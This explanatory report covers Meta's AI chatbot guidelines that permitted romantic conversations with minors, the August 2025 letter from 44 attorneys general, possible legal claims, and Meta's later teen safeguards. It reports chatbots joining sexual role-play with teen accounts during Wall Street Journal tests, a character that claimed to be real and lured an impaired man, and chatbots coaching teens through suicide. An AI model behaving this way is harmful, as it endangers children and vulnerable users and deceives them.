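# Meta's response to the 44 attorneys general letter on AI chatbots and children

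## Meta's chatbot guidelines and how they became public

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers AI chatbots in all three apps to users aged 13 and over. On 14 August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed those chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Eleven days later 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies accountable for knowingly harming children through their chatbots. Meta had already explained the rules to Reuters by then, and it made its largest changes for teenagers later.

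### The assistant and the characters

The Meta AI assistant is a single general-purpose chatbot, Meta's counterpart to ChatGPT. People ask it for travel plans, homework help or pictures, in a private chat or by calling it into a group conversation. ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI*, which Meta hosts on its website for families, described the assistant in April 2025 as available to everyone. In a letter that May, the office of the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) said nearly a billion people used it each month.

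AI characters are chatbots with a name, a personality, a tone of voice and a picture. In July 2024, Meta opened AI Studio, its tool for making them, to users in the United States (Meta, 2024). Users could start from a template or from scratch, then keep the character private, share it with friends or publish it. The examples Meta showed at the launch were tame: a chef's advice on eating abroad, a photographer's guide to lenses and a talking stress ball. Instagram creators could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer their fans.

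Meta has made characters of its own as well. It released 28 of them in the autumn of 2023, many tied to celebrities, and deleted them within a year. By August 2025, as the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, found, Meta's platforms carried thousands of chatbots, most of which users had built by customising a Meta template. (In August 2026 Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, though the existing ones still run.)

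The difference between the characters and the assistant matters because Meta's later promises treat them separately. For instance, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced parental controls that included a switch to turn off one-on-one chats with characters but left the assistant on. In practice, the two are harder to separate. The assistant could speak in the voices of well-known actors, and the South Carolina office described it as able to take on personas too. A teenager who loses access to the characters may therefore still be able to role-play with the assistant, depending on what Meta lets it do.

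### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The Wall Street Journal published a months-long investigation into both kinds of chatbot on 26 April 2025. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 and held hundreds of conversations that escalated to sexual topics, to see whether Meta's safeguards worked.

The Journal found that Meta's assistant and user-made characters often took part in sexual role-play, and sometimes escalated it, with accounts that Meta had strong reason to believe belonged to minors. It also found that some chatbots joined in sexual talk while playing a child. The celebrity voices were no safer, although Nusca (2025) noted in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they’re happy to make things* that the actors' contracts restricted that kind of use.

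The Journal also reported that staff in several departments had raised concerns, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed for looser limits to make the chatbots more engaging. One result was that Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations*, citing the Journal, traced the push to Zuckerberg's anger in 2023 that his teams were being too cautious. One employee reportedly wrote that "we should not be testing these capabilities on youth". Meta denied to the Journal that Zuckerberg had "resisted adding safeguards".

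Meta did not dispute that the test conversations had happened. In a statement reproduced in Information Age's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors*, a spokesperson called the testing manipulative and the scenarios "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The company also said that, over 30 days, sexual content had made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18.

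That 0.02% figure doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop a determined teenager, which is what the Journal's testers wanted to know. They found that the safeguards would not. Meta had a fair point that hundreds of conversations by adults trying to provoke a failure can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. But 0.02% is 200 responses in every million, and without the total number of responses, nobody outside Meta can work out how many children received them. Meta's complaint about people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products" is also less reassuring than it was presumably meant to be, because bored teenagers may do the same.

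Information Age reported that Meta had changed its assistant so that it would no longer engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, a safeguard that works only where Meta knows the user's age. Within days of the Journal's story, 404 Media tested access to the page for creating and discovering characters. *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that several accounts with under-18 birthdays got an error message, while adult accounts still got in. A US Senate (2025) letter to Zuckerberg, dated 29 April, called the chatbots' behaviour "a flagrant violation of the trust" that families place in Meta's platforms.

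The document that surfaced in August made it much harder for outsiders to believe that Meta had sensible rules and had only failed to make its software follow them.

### The internal guidelines

Jeff Horwitz, who had written the Journal's story before he reported on Meta for Reuters, obtained a document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Companies train chatbots partly by having people write and grade sample replies, and those people need to know which replies are permissible. The guidelines defined what was allowed for Meta's staff and contractors, often by setting an "acceptable" reply beside an "unacceptable" one. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

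The guidelines allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to remark on a child's attractiveness. They also gave sample lines for romantic role-play with a high school student. They prohibited chatbots from describing a child under 13 "in terms that indicate they are sexually desirable". Engadget reported that they also prohibited describing sexual acts in conversations with minors.

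Thirteen is the minimum age for using the chatbots, so the rule about desirability covered only children too young to use them. For users aged 13 to 17, the only restriction in the published passages was the rule against describing sexual acts. Anything short of that, including a chatbot playing a teenager's lover, counted as acceptable.

However, the guidelines cautioned that "acceptable" output was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." The term set the limit of what a chatbot could produce without breaking the rules, not how Meta wanted it to behave. Reuters published no passage instructing staff to make chatbots flirt with children, which some of the angrier critics overlooked.

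The caveat helps Meta less than it might seem to, because a contractor deciding whether a reply needs correcting has to know the limit of what is acceptable, and these guidelines allowed a romantic reply to a 14-year-old. Horwitz, drawing on the document and interviews with people familiar with the training, went further and concluded that Meta's policies had treated romantic overtures as a feature of the product.

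The document was similarly permissive on subjects that had little to do with children, so its passages on romance were not an isolated lapse. It allowed chatbots to produce a false story about a living person if they labelled it untrue, and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It also included a sample reply recommending healing crystals for advanced colon cancer, with the explanation that there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

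### What Meta said to Reuters

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company had removed the passages permitting flirtation and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier in August. He told Reuters that the passages were "erroneous" and conflicted with Meta's policies. He said Meta had clear policies for AI characters that "prohibit content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors".

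Stone also admitted that such conversations with children should never have been allowed and that Meta had enforced its prohibition on them inconsistently. These admissions are in tension, since he conceded that something had permitted the conversations but also treated them as forbidden all along.

Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, though it was still working on the document as a whole. The provisions on false information stayed, as did those allowing romantic role-play with adults. Meta had no comment on the examples about race or violence. It also declined to give Reuters the updated guidelines, so outsiders had only Meta's word for the removal and could not see what had replaced the deleted passages.

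Horwitz's companion report showed that the rules for adults mattered too. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had been failing since a stroke, had exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character made by Meta. The chatbot told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train in March 2025 and died three days later. The guidelines did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Meta would not say why it let them claim to be real or start romantic conversations.

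### Whether the passages were an error

"Erroneous" could mean that someone added lines to a long working document without approval from anyone in charge, or that the people in charge approved those lines and the company now thinks they were wrong. Meta's wording leans towards the first, which is the more comfortable admission for the company. In a longer version of its statement, given to Engadget, Meta said that separate from its policies there were "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" from teams grappling with hypothetical scenarios.

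This account has some merit, since a lawyer who approves 200 pages may not have weighed every example. The report of the sign-off comes from the document itself, and no published record shows who read which passage. Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* paraphrased a Meta spokesperson as saying the notes had been "added" to the underlying policy document. If staff added them after the approval, the approval does not cover them.

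Still, the text looks deliberate. The line about romantic conversations is a general rule about what is acceptable, whereas a stray annotation would more likely be a single bad sample reply. A corresponding rule about what is forbidden includes an age limit, so someone had thought about where to put the boundary. The rule allowing romantic conversations also matches the Journal's April report of a deliberate exemption for romantic role-play. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected the company's wish to increase engagement with its chatbots.

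The timing also counts against Meta. In April it faced a national scandal over sexual role-play with minors and changed its products in response. But its written guidelines still permitted romantic role-play with minors until August, when a reporter asked about it. Either nobody checked the guidelines after the Journal's story, or somebody did and left those passages in. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Meta says it acted slightly earlier, after receiving the reporter's questions, but that was still about four months after the scandal in April.

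It is more likely, then, that people at Meta made a decision the company later disowned. It is much less certain how senior they were. The legal, policy and engineering teams are answerable for the document because they signed off on it, but that does not prove that the chief ethicist read the passages on children and approved of them. Earlier drafts with dates and names would probably settle the matter.

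Senator Josh Hawley (2025), a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation on 15 August. He gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every version of the guidelines and show who had decided to change them. Hawley also joined a bipartisan group of senators, led by the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, in a letter pressing Zuckerberg to bar targeted advertising to minors and spend more on studying how chatbots affect children's development.

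## The letter of 25 August 2025

Four attorneys general led the letter: Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, both Republicans, and Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, both Democrats. Forty others also signed it. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), their nonpartisan forum, sent the letter to the companies' chief executives.

### Signatories and recipients

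The phrase "44 states" comes from the attorneys general's own announcements, such as the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025). The phrase is imprecise, because the copy of the letter that NAAG (2025) published has signatures from 42 states and two Pacific territories, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands.

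Alabama, Kansas, Maryland, Michigan, Montana, Oregon, Texas and Wisconsin did not sign the letter, though Texas had already taken a more serious step. A week earlier, it had opened a formal investigation of Meta's AI Studio and the chatbot service Character.AI, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

Counts of the recipients vary even more. The letter lists 13 addressees: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. But Replika is a companion chatbot made by Luka, so the letter addresses 12 companies. The Illinois announcement and the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads 44 AGs* (2025) also list 12 recipients, but only because they omit Character Technologies and count Luka and Replika separately. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot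 Companies* lists 11, leaving out Microsoft and Nomi AI. NAAG's own announcement names only eight of the better-known firms, as examples.

### The text

The attorneys general began by saying they were resolved to use "every facet of our authority" to protect children from predatory AI products. They praised the companies' inventions and wished them success, then turned to Meta, whose policies they said gave them "an instructive opportunity" to explain their concerns. They wrote that Meta's internal documents showed it had approved assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. They said they were "uniformly revolted" and that the conduct appeared to break their criminal laws, but they didn't name a specific law.

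Their account of the guidelines isn't quite accurate. The quoted phrase is Reuters' summary of the passages Meta deleted, and the eight-year-old comes from a separate example. In that example, as described in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story carried by Global News, a chatbot admires the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Reuters did not report an example of romantic role-play with a child of eight, though the attorneys general may have drawn a fair inference, since the rule on romantic conversations, as Reuters quoted it, had no minimum age.

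In a footnote, the attorneys general said the letter did not cover the guidelines' provisions on false information and demeaning statements, which many of them planned to address separately.

The attorneys general then argued that the problem went beyond Meta. They cited a lawsuit against Google over a highly sexualised chatbot that had allegedly steered a teenager towards suicide, and another over a Character.AI chatbot that had allegedly hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents. No court had tested either allegation. The Google case is almost certainly the one that Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, brought over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and Google was a co-defendant. The attorneys general gave no examples involving the other nine companies. Their evidence against Meta was much stronger, because it came from Meta's own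 document.

The attorneys general wrote that because the companies benefit from children's engagement, they have "a legal obligation to them as consumers". This was the closest they came to naming a branch of law. They also called the companies the most immediate line of defence, since the companies can see how children use their products.

The letter then states its broadest principle, that conduct which would be unlawful for a human is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". This is hard to dispute as a moral claim but harder to apply in a criminal court, because many offences against children depend on what the offender intended, and a chatbot has no intentions that a court would recognise. A prosecutor would have to show that the people who built or ran it had that intent, or at least the knowledge.

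The attorneys general compared this with social media. In their view, social media companies had ignored warnings and pushed a product on every child, while treating broken families as insignificant next to engagement figures. They put part of the blame on government watchdogs, who "did not do their job fast enough". Many of the signatories had been suing Meta over Facebook and Instagram since 2023, long after teenagers had adopted both.

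The attorneys general then urged the companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent" and err on the side of their safety, and told them, "Don't hurt kids." They ended the letter with "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

The word "knowingly" narrows that threat considerably. A company that hurt children through carelessness would break the attorneys general's rule without doing what they threatened to punish. Meta could not easily rely on this distinction, because its own staff had written down what its chatbots were allowed to say to a child.

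### What the letter required of Meta

Legally, the letter was a warning. The 44 attorneys general could have formally demanded documents or asked a court to order a practice stopped, but they did neither, and discarding the letter would have broken no law. NAAG acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) describes it as putting the companies "on notice". Such notice is useful in a later lawsuit because a company that has received a warning will struggle to plead ignorance.

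The letter contains no question, deadline or request for a reply, and it doesn't name any product changes. Some attorneys general made it sound more demanding in their publicity. In the Tennessee and Illinois announcements, the coalition demands that company policies include guardrails against sexualising children. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, Arizona's Kris Mayes demanded "immediate and effective safeguards". Guardrails are a reasonable inference from the letter's "Don't hurt kids", but the letter doesn't specify any.

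Meta therefore had no deadline to meet and no request to fulfill, so a later safety feature, however well it fits what the attorneys general wanted, counts as an answer to the letter only if Meta presented it as one. Companies could still reply, and Replika did so by the next afternoon. In a statement to 404 Media, it called the conduct described in the letter "indefensible on any AI platform" and stressed that its own product was for adults only.

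Attorneys general had asked Meta for much more in an earlier letter. On 27 May 2025, a month after the Wall Street Journal's investigation, 28 attorneys general's offices, all held by Republicans, wrote to Jennifer Newstead, Meta's chief legal officer. In the letter, which was on the South Carolina Attorney General's letterhead, they asked six questions and wanted answers by 10 June. They asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play, whether it was still available, whether users under 18 could take part, and whether anyone could take part with personas presented as under 18. The other two questions were whether Meta intended to cut off access in each of these last two cases.

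There is no public record of a reply from Meta to the May letter. Meta may have answered privately, but the attorneys general didn't mention an answer in August, when they said the May letter concerned "a damningly similar matter". A candid reply would have been awkward because Meta's guidelines still allowed romantic role-play with minors in June.

Twenty-four of the 28 offices signed again in August; Alabama, Kansas, Montana and Texas did not. Eighteen states with Democratic attorneys general joined them, along with the two territories. The August letter had far broader support than the May letter but asked for less. One likely reason is that questions written for Meta's chatbots made little sense for Apple or Microsoft. That December, though, a coalition of attorneys general made specific requests of Meta and 13 other companies, calling on them to adopt safety testing, consumer warnings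 and recall procedures, the Hartford Business Journal reported.

### How consumer protection law could reach a chatbot

State consumer protection laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Legislators did not write them with chatbots in mind, but the laws are broad enough to give attorneys general two possible grounds for cases about chatbots.

In a deception case, the state compares what the company told the public with how the product behaves or with what the company left out. The attorneys general had outlined such a case in May, when they complained that Meta had avoided mentioning companionship and romantic role-play in its guide for parents. An unfairness case concerns the product itself, such as a chatbot offered to teenagers without adequate testing or age checks.

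States have since used both theories against other chatbot companies. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, Arizona accused the company of, among other things, making false statements about safety for teenagers, concealing design features that foster dependence, and failing to verify ages or test adequately, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

A state would have difficulty proving that Meta's chatbots harmed children. The guidelines show what Meta permitted, but not that a chatbot had such a conversation with a real child or that the child was harmed. The Journal's tests don't show this either, because the testers were adults. To prove an injury, a state would need chat records, most of which Meta holds, and a way to separate the chatbot's effect from other influences on the teenager. Deception is usually easier to prove, since many state laws let an attorney general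 act against a misleading claim without showing that it hurt anyone.

Meta could also argue that a chatbot's replies are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Character Technologies tried this in Garcia's case. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge rejected the argument "at least for now" and let the case proceed, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, objects that she gave the question only a cursory analysis. The parties later settled, leaving the question without a final ruling. The argument would be stronger for the flirtation Meta's guidelines allowed than for explicit material, because American law gives states more room to keep sexual content from minors than to forbid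 flirtation.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from holding an online service liable as the publisher or speaker of information that another person provided. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the author but not Meta. A chatbot's reply, however, comes from the company's own model. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the section, says in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that a company is immune only if it did not help create the content.

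Other lawyers find the question less clear. *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, published by The Regulatory Review (2026), points out that a chatbot's answer belongs wholly to neither the user who prompted it nor the chatbot. That ambiguity could help Meta more than most of its rivals, because ordinary users designed most of its AI characters. Meta could say that whoever created a seductive character supplied the offending content. This argument is weak where Meta's model generated the sentences and Meta's guidelines allowed them, and weaker still for the assistant, which Meta designed itself.

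In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. The ruling helps attorneys general, because even a weak Section 230 argument could previously end a lawsuit before the company had to hand over documents. Mike Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, condemns the decision for removing early dismissal, which he regards as the whole point of the law.

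A deception case avoids most of these difficulties. Section 230 gives Meta little protection because its assurances to parents are its own words, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Deception is therefore the safest claim to bring against Meta, although it punishes the company for misdescribing its chatbots and not directly for what they said to children.

### Skrmetti's distinction

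In announcing the letter, Skrmetti argued that Meta's conduct was worse than a malfunction. An algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, he said, but it is another thing for people running a company "to adopt guidelines that affirmatively authorize grooming".

He was right that written permission matters. A chatbot's faulty reply may surprise everyone at the company, but a written rule shows that somebody considered the conduct and accepted it. Such a rule is good evidence of knowledge, which the letter's closing threat depends on.

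"Grooming" goes too far, though, because it means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them. The published passages did not extend to sexual acts or state abuse as a purpose, although romantic attention to children can resemble the early stages of grooming.

The distinction between the algorithm and the guidelines is also less clear than Skrmetti suggested. Because Meta trained the chatbots under the guidelines, a flirtatious reply to a 14-year-old could be a malfunction or behaviour that the training had encouraged, and the child would see no difference. A malfunction is also no longer an innocent mistake once the company knows about it. In May, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids* (2025), Skrmetti had said that Meta needed to get the problem "fixed immediately".

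What Meta knew and how quickly it acted are a better test than whether the fault lay in its software or its rules. Used alone, Skrmetti's distinction between the two would favour a company that never wrote down its standards, even if its chatbots behaved worse.

He may also have been wrong about which is harder to fix, the document or the chatbots. Meta deleted the offending passages within two weeks of Reuters' questions, but editing a document doesn't change a model already trained under it. To change what the chatbots said to teenagers, Meta would have to retrain them or filter their replies, and then check that it had worked.

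## What Meta said and promised after the letter

Meta said within days of the letter that it was retraining its chatbots, but it does not appear to have answered the letter itself. 404 Media asked Meta for comment and got no immediate response. The site's update the next afternoon included a statement from Replika but none from Meta. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* included no comment from Meta either. Meta may have written privately to NAAG or to individual attorneys general, but neither side seems to have mentioned it.

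Meta reached an agreement with most attorneys general a year and a day after the letter, but it concerned harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) summarised the main terms as daily time limits, night-time blocks, muted notifications during school hours and new parental controls.

Meta gave its own reasons for the chatbot changes it announced after the letter, and didn't present any of the changes as a reply to the attorneys general. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) describes the first change as a response to the revelations about Meta's chatbots and to mounting political pressure. That is a reasonable reading of the timing, but the pressure had several sources, and nobody outside Meta can say how much the letter added. Hawley had opened his investigation two weeks earlier, and a California couple had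 just sued OpenAI over the death of their teenage son.

### The interim measures of August 2025

On Friday 29 August 2025, four days after the letter, Meta told the news site TechCrunch that it would change how its chatbots interacted with teens. According to the BBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide*, the chatbots would no longer discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teens and would direct them to expert resources instead. Meta would also temporarily limit which chatbots teens could use. It said the updates were still in progress.

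The retraining also covered romance, though reports differ on how much. The A.V. Club's *Meta chatbots will now avoid bringing up topics like suicide and self-harm* describes a ban on "potentially inappropriate" romantic topics, which would leave Meta to decide what was appropriate. The Decoder describes a ban on any romantic or sexualised content. Meta called the changes interim and said it was planning stronger protections for minors.

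The limit on characters was aimed at those made by other users. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes it as keeping minors away from custom chatbots designed for sexual role-play. Reuters reported the same day that this part of the business was lax. According to the BBC, people including a Meta employee had used Meta's tools to make flirtatious "parody" chatbots of female celebrities. The tools also let users create chatbots impersonating child celebrities, and in one case produced a photorealistic shirtless image of a young male star. Meta removed several of the chatbots and said its rules forbade direct impersonation of public figures.

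Meta called the new safeguards "an extra precaution". A spokesperson said Meta's chatbots had always had safeguards for teens, and that the company had designed the chatbots to answer safely when someone brought up suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. But according to MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*, Meta also acknowledged that it had allowed its chatbots to talk with teens about those subjects and about romance.

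On suicide and eating disorders, the two statements are compatible. A company can reasonably decide that a chatbot should talk carefully with a distressed teenager rather than turn them away, then change its mind when that approach fails. Meta's approach had failed badly. MediaPost also reports that The Washington Post had found Meta's chatbots coaching teen accounts through suicide, with one chatbot planning a joint suicide and bringing it up again later. But there is no similar defence for romance, and nobody at Meta has explained what a safe romantic conversation between a chatbot and a 14-year-old would have looked like.

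Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, welcomed the measures but told the BBC that Meta should have done robust safety testing before releasing the chatbots. He wanted Ofcom, the British regulator, to be ready to investigate if the updates failed.

### Markey's warning and Meta's reasons

On 8 September, Senator Markey (2025) asked Zuckerberg to stop everyone under 18 from using Meta's chatbots. He had made the same request on 27 September 2023, in the autumn Meta released its first characters. He warned then that the company was "rushing out a product prematurely" without considering the consequences for young people, and asked whether it had studied the social and emotional effects.

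Kevin Martin, Meta's vice president for North America policy, wrote back four weeks later. Markey says that Meta ignored the question about research, and he concluded that it was either hiding its research or not doing any. Meta confirmed that it trained its AI on teenagers' conversations, which Martin called "imperative" given how widely useful the features were. Markey found this especially troubling because Zuckerberg had since suggested that people without a therapist would have an AI, and no real therapist would treat a patient's confidences that way.

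His main accusation was that Meta was warned in 2023, carried on, and changed its rules only after Reuters made them public. Meta said the passages on romance were errors and described the August measures as an addition to its existing safeguards.

Markey is right that Meta had long known of the general risk, but his broad 2023 warning doesn't show that anyone senior knew the guidelines allowed romance with children. The Wall Street Journal's April 2025 story is better evidence for that part of his case because it gave Meta specific notice of what its chatbots were saying to teen accounts. Since a precaution is taken before harm occurs, Meta's word "precaution" is hard to accept after that story.

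Markey asked for written answers by 29 September. He requested a copy of the guidelines, an explanation of how Meta added and approved examples, and current samples of acceptable replies to minors. He also asked whether the staff who probe the chatbots for weaknesses used the document, and whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation with a user who admitted to being under 13.

### The parental controls of October 2025

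In mid-October, Meta said that it had updated its AI for teens using the standards for films suitable for ages 13 and over, and had begun introducing the change in English in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Then, on 17 October, Mosseri and Wang set out three controls that Meta planned to give parents. Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with all AI characters, block particular characters, and see the topics their teen discussed with characters and with the Meta AI assistant. They would not be able to turn off the assistant.

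None of the three was ready, but Meta said it was building them and would start with Instagram in early 2026, in English, in the same four countries. It said it wanted to support parents as they helped their teens navigate AI, and that it had to be careful with updates affecting billions of users.

Mosseri and Wang also said teens could already use only a limited group of characters, which focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and not romance. By Meta's account, then, the company had carried out the August limit on characters within seven weeks. The two also said parents could already see whether their teen was chatting with characters and could limit total time in an app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

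The film standard is less useful for chatbots than it sounds, because a film made for 13-year-olds can show a love story but can't engage the viewer in a romance, as a chatbot can. Romance with the user therefore needs a separate rule, whatever the rating. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the American film industry's trade body, Meta also softened the comparison by adding a note that the association had neither rated nor endorsed Meta's settings.

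The October plan also relied heavily on parents. Meta would leave the characters on unless a parent had set up supervision, knew what an AI character was and decided to block it. The attorneys general had asked the companies to look at children through a parent's eyes, but Meta proposed to leave much of the oversight to parents. Many parents had reason to pay attention, since about half of teens were regularly turning to AI companions (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*).

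### The pause of January 2026

On 23 January 2026, before parents got the first of the planned controls, Meta said it would suspend teens' access to all existing AI characters, in all its apps and worldwide, "starting in the coming weeks". Teens kept access to Meta's AI assistant. The suspension covered anyone who had given a teen birthday and anyone who claimed to be an adult but whom Meta's age prediction software identified as a probable teen. It was to last until a new version of the characters was ready, and Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026) confirmed that this version would come with parental controls.

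This went further than the October promise. Meta had turned AI characters off for every teen it could identify, so parents no longer had to know about the characters or turn them off themselves. This was about half of what Markey had asked for, since he wanted minors off the assistant too.

Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, noted that Meta disclosed the pause quietly, on a Friday, by updating its October blog post, and gave no date for the characters' return.

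Meta said it cut off teens' access to its AI characters because it had started rebuilding them for both adults and teens and did not want to build the parental controls twice. Its spokesperson Sophie Vogel gave this reason to The Verge, in a story that Ammon News reprinted as *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. That explains why the controls were late, but not why teens had to lose the characters in the meantime. Adults kept the old version while Meta worked on the new one, and teens could have too if Meta had thought it safe enough.

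The engineering reason may well be true, but Meta probably had other motives too. Oreskovic pointed out that a trial in New Mexico over child sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms was days away, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that another, in Los Angeles over harm to children from its apps, was due the following week. Character.AI had barred teens from its chatbots the previous autumn. Meta had also promised controls for "early next year", and pausing the characters let it avoid either missing that date or building something it planned to discard.

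Meta said it had not given up on characters for teens. Diallo (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the new ones would give age-appropriate answers and keep to education, sports and hobbies. Meta had said in October that it already limited teens' characters to those subjects. The parental controls would be the main addition, at least for a worried parent.

### What a 15-year-old could do

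In July 2025, an American 15-year-old who had given Instagram her real birthday could use Meta's AI assistant freely. If she sent it a romantic message, Meta's guidelines allowed it to reply romantically as long as it did not describe sexual acts. Meta had said in the spring that the assistant no longer engaged in sexual role-play with accounts like hers. If she raised suicide or an eating disorder, it could discuss the subject with her.

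Her access to characters that month is less certain. The block on AI Studio that 404 Media found in late April may not have lasted until July, and she may have been able to reach a character another way. Meta's decision in August to keep teens away from sexualised characters makes little sense unless some teens could still reach them. She could probably have found one, and the guidelines would have let it play her boyfriend.

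By September 2025, both kinds of chatbot were supposed to decline romantic conversation and direct her to expert help if she mentioned self-harm. She had lost, or was about to lose, access to the characters built for sexual role-play, though she could still chat with others. Meta described the work as in progress, so the chatbots might have behaved the old way on one day and the new way on another. Her parents could not yet switch the characters off.

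Once the pause took effect in early 2026, she could not chat with any AI characters. She could still ask the assistant for help with her homework, and Meta's rules still required it to refuse romantic conversations.

Identifying teens correctly became more important as Meta tightened its rules for them. A minor who had told Instagram she was 19 would keep access to the AI characters unless age prediction caught her, and Meta's guidelines, as of August 2025, allowed romantic role-play with adults.

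### The promises by December 2026

Meta did launch the topic insights for its assistant on 23 April 2026, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and said parents elsewhere would have them within weeks. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) says parents using supervision on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram can see what their teen has asked about in that app over the past week, even where the assistant refused to answer. The American Bazaar (2026) wrote that the plans to let parents block characters had "shifted" by then, because teens could no longer use the characters.

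The insights show parents at most ten broad topics, such as School or Health and Well-being, and never the messages themselves. Each topic has sub-topics, but according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a question about any one of them brings up the whole list. If a boy asks how to help a friend get on with his siblings, his parents will see Relationships with a list of sub-topics including "couples", "relationship struggles" and "interactions with AI", and they can't tell which one he asked about. Parents may see no topics at all if a teen's messages are very short.

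There is a decent argument for keeping the insights vague, since a teenager who knows that a parent will read every word may stop asking about things that matter. Teens can see the same list as their parents, and Meta worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on questions parents could use to start a conversation. But parents can't use the insights to detect a chatbot's misbehaviour, because they don't see its replies.

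They also reach only families that have set up supervision. Meta said enrollment among American teens had more than doubled in a year but did not give a figure.

Meta said in April that it was developing alerts for parents whose teen tried to discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI assistant. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reports that Meta announced the alerts in July, along with emergency response features. Meta also set up an AI Wellbeing Expert Council, whose role is limited to advising on its products for teens.

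On 5 October 2026, Meta began extending parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app, which its tools had not previously covered. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents could now see topics from that app too and could move their teen from the default 13+ setting to a stricter one called Limited Content. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the tools as global. Limited Content narrows what the assistant will discuss but doesn't turn it off, so parents still could not disable the assistant, a limit Meta had set in October 2025.

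The characters do not appear to have returned for teens by December 2026. Meta says on its help page for parents, in a version from after the April launch, that teens can chat only with the assistant and that it has removed their routes into AI Studio. The company has given no date for the new version. In August 2026 it decided to stop everyone from creating or editing characters, which could be part of the rebuilding or a sign that it has lost interest in them. By December, the pause that Meta called temporary had lasted more than ten months, and parents still had no version of the character controls promised for early 2026.

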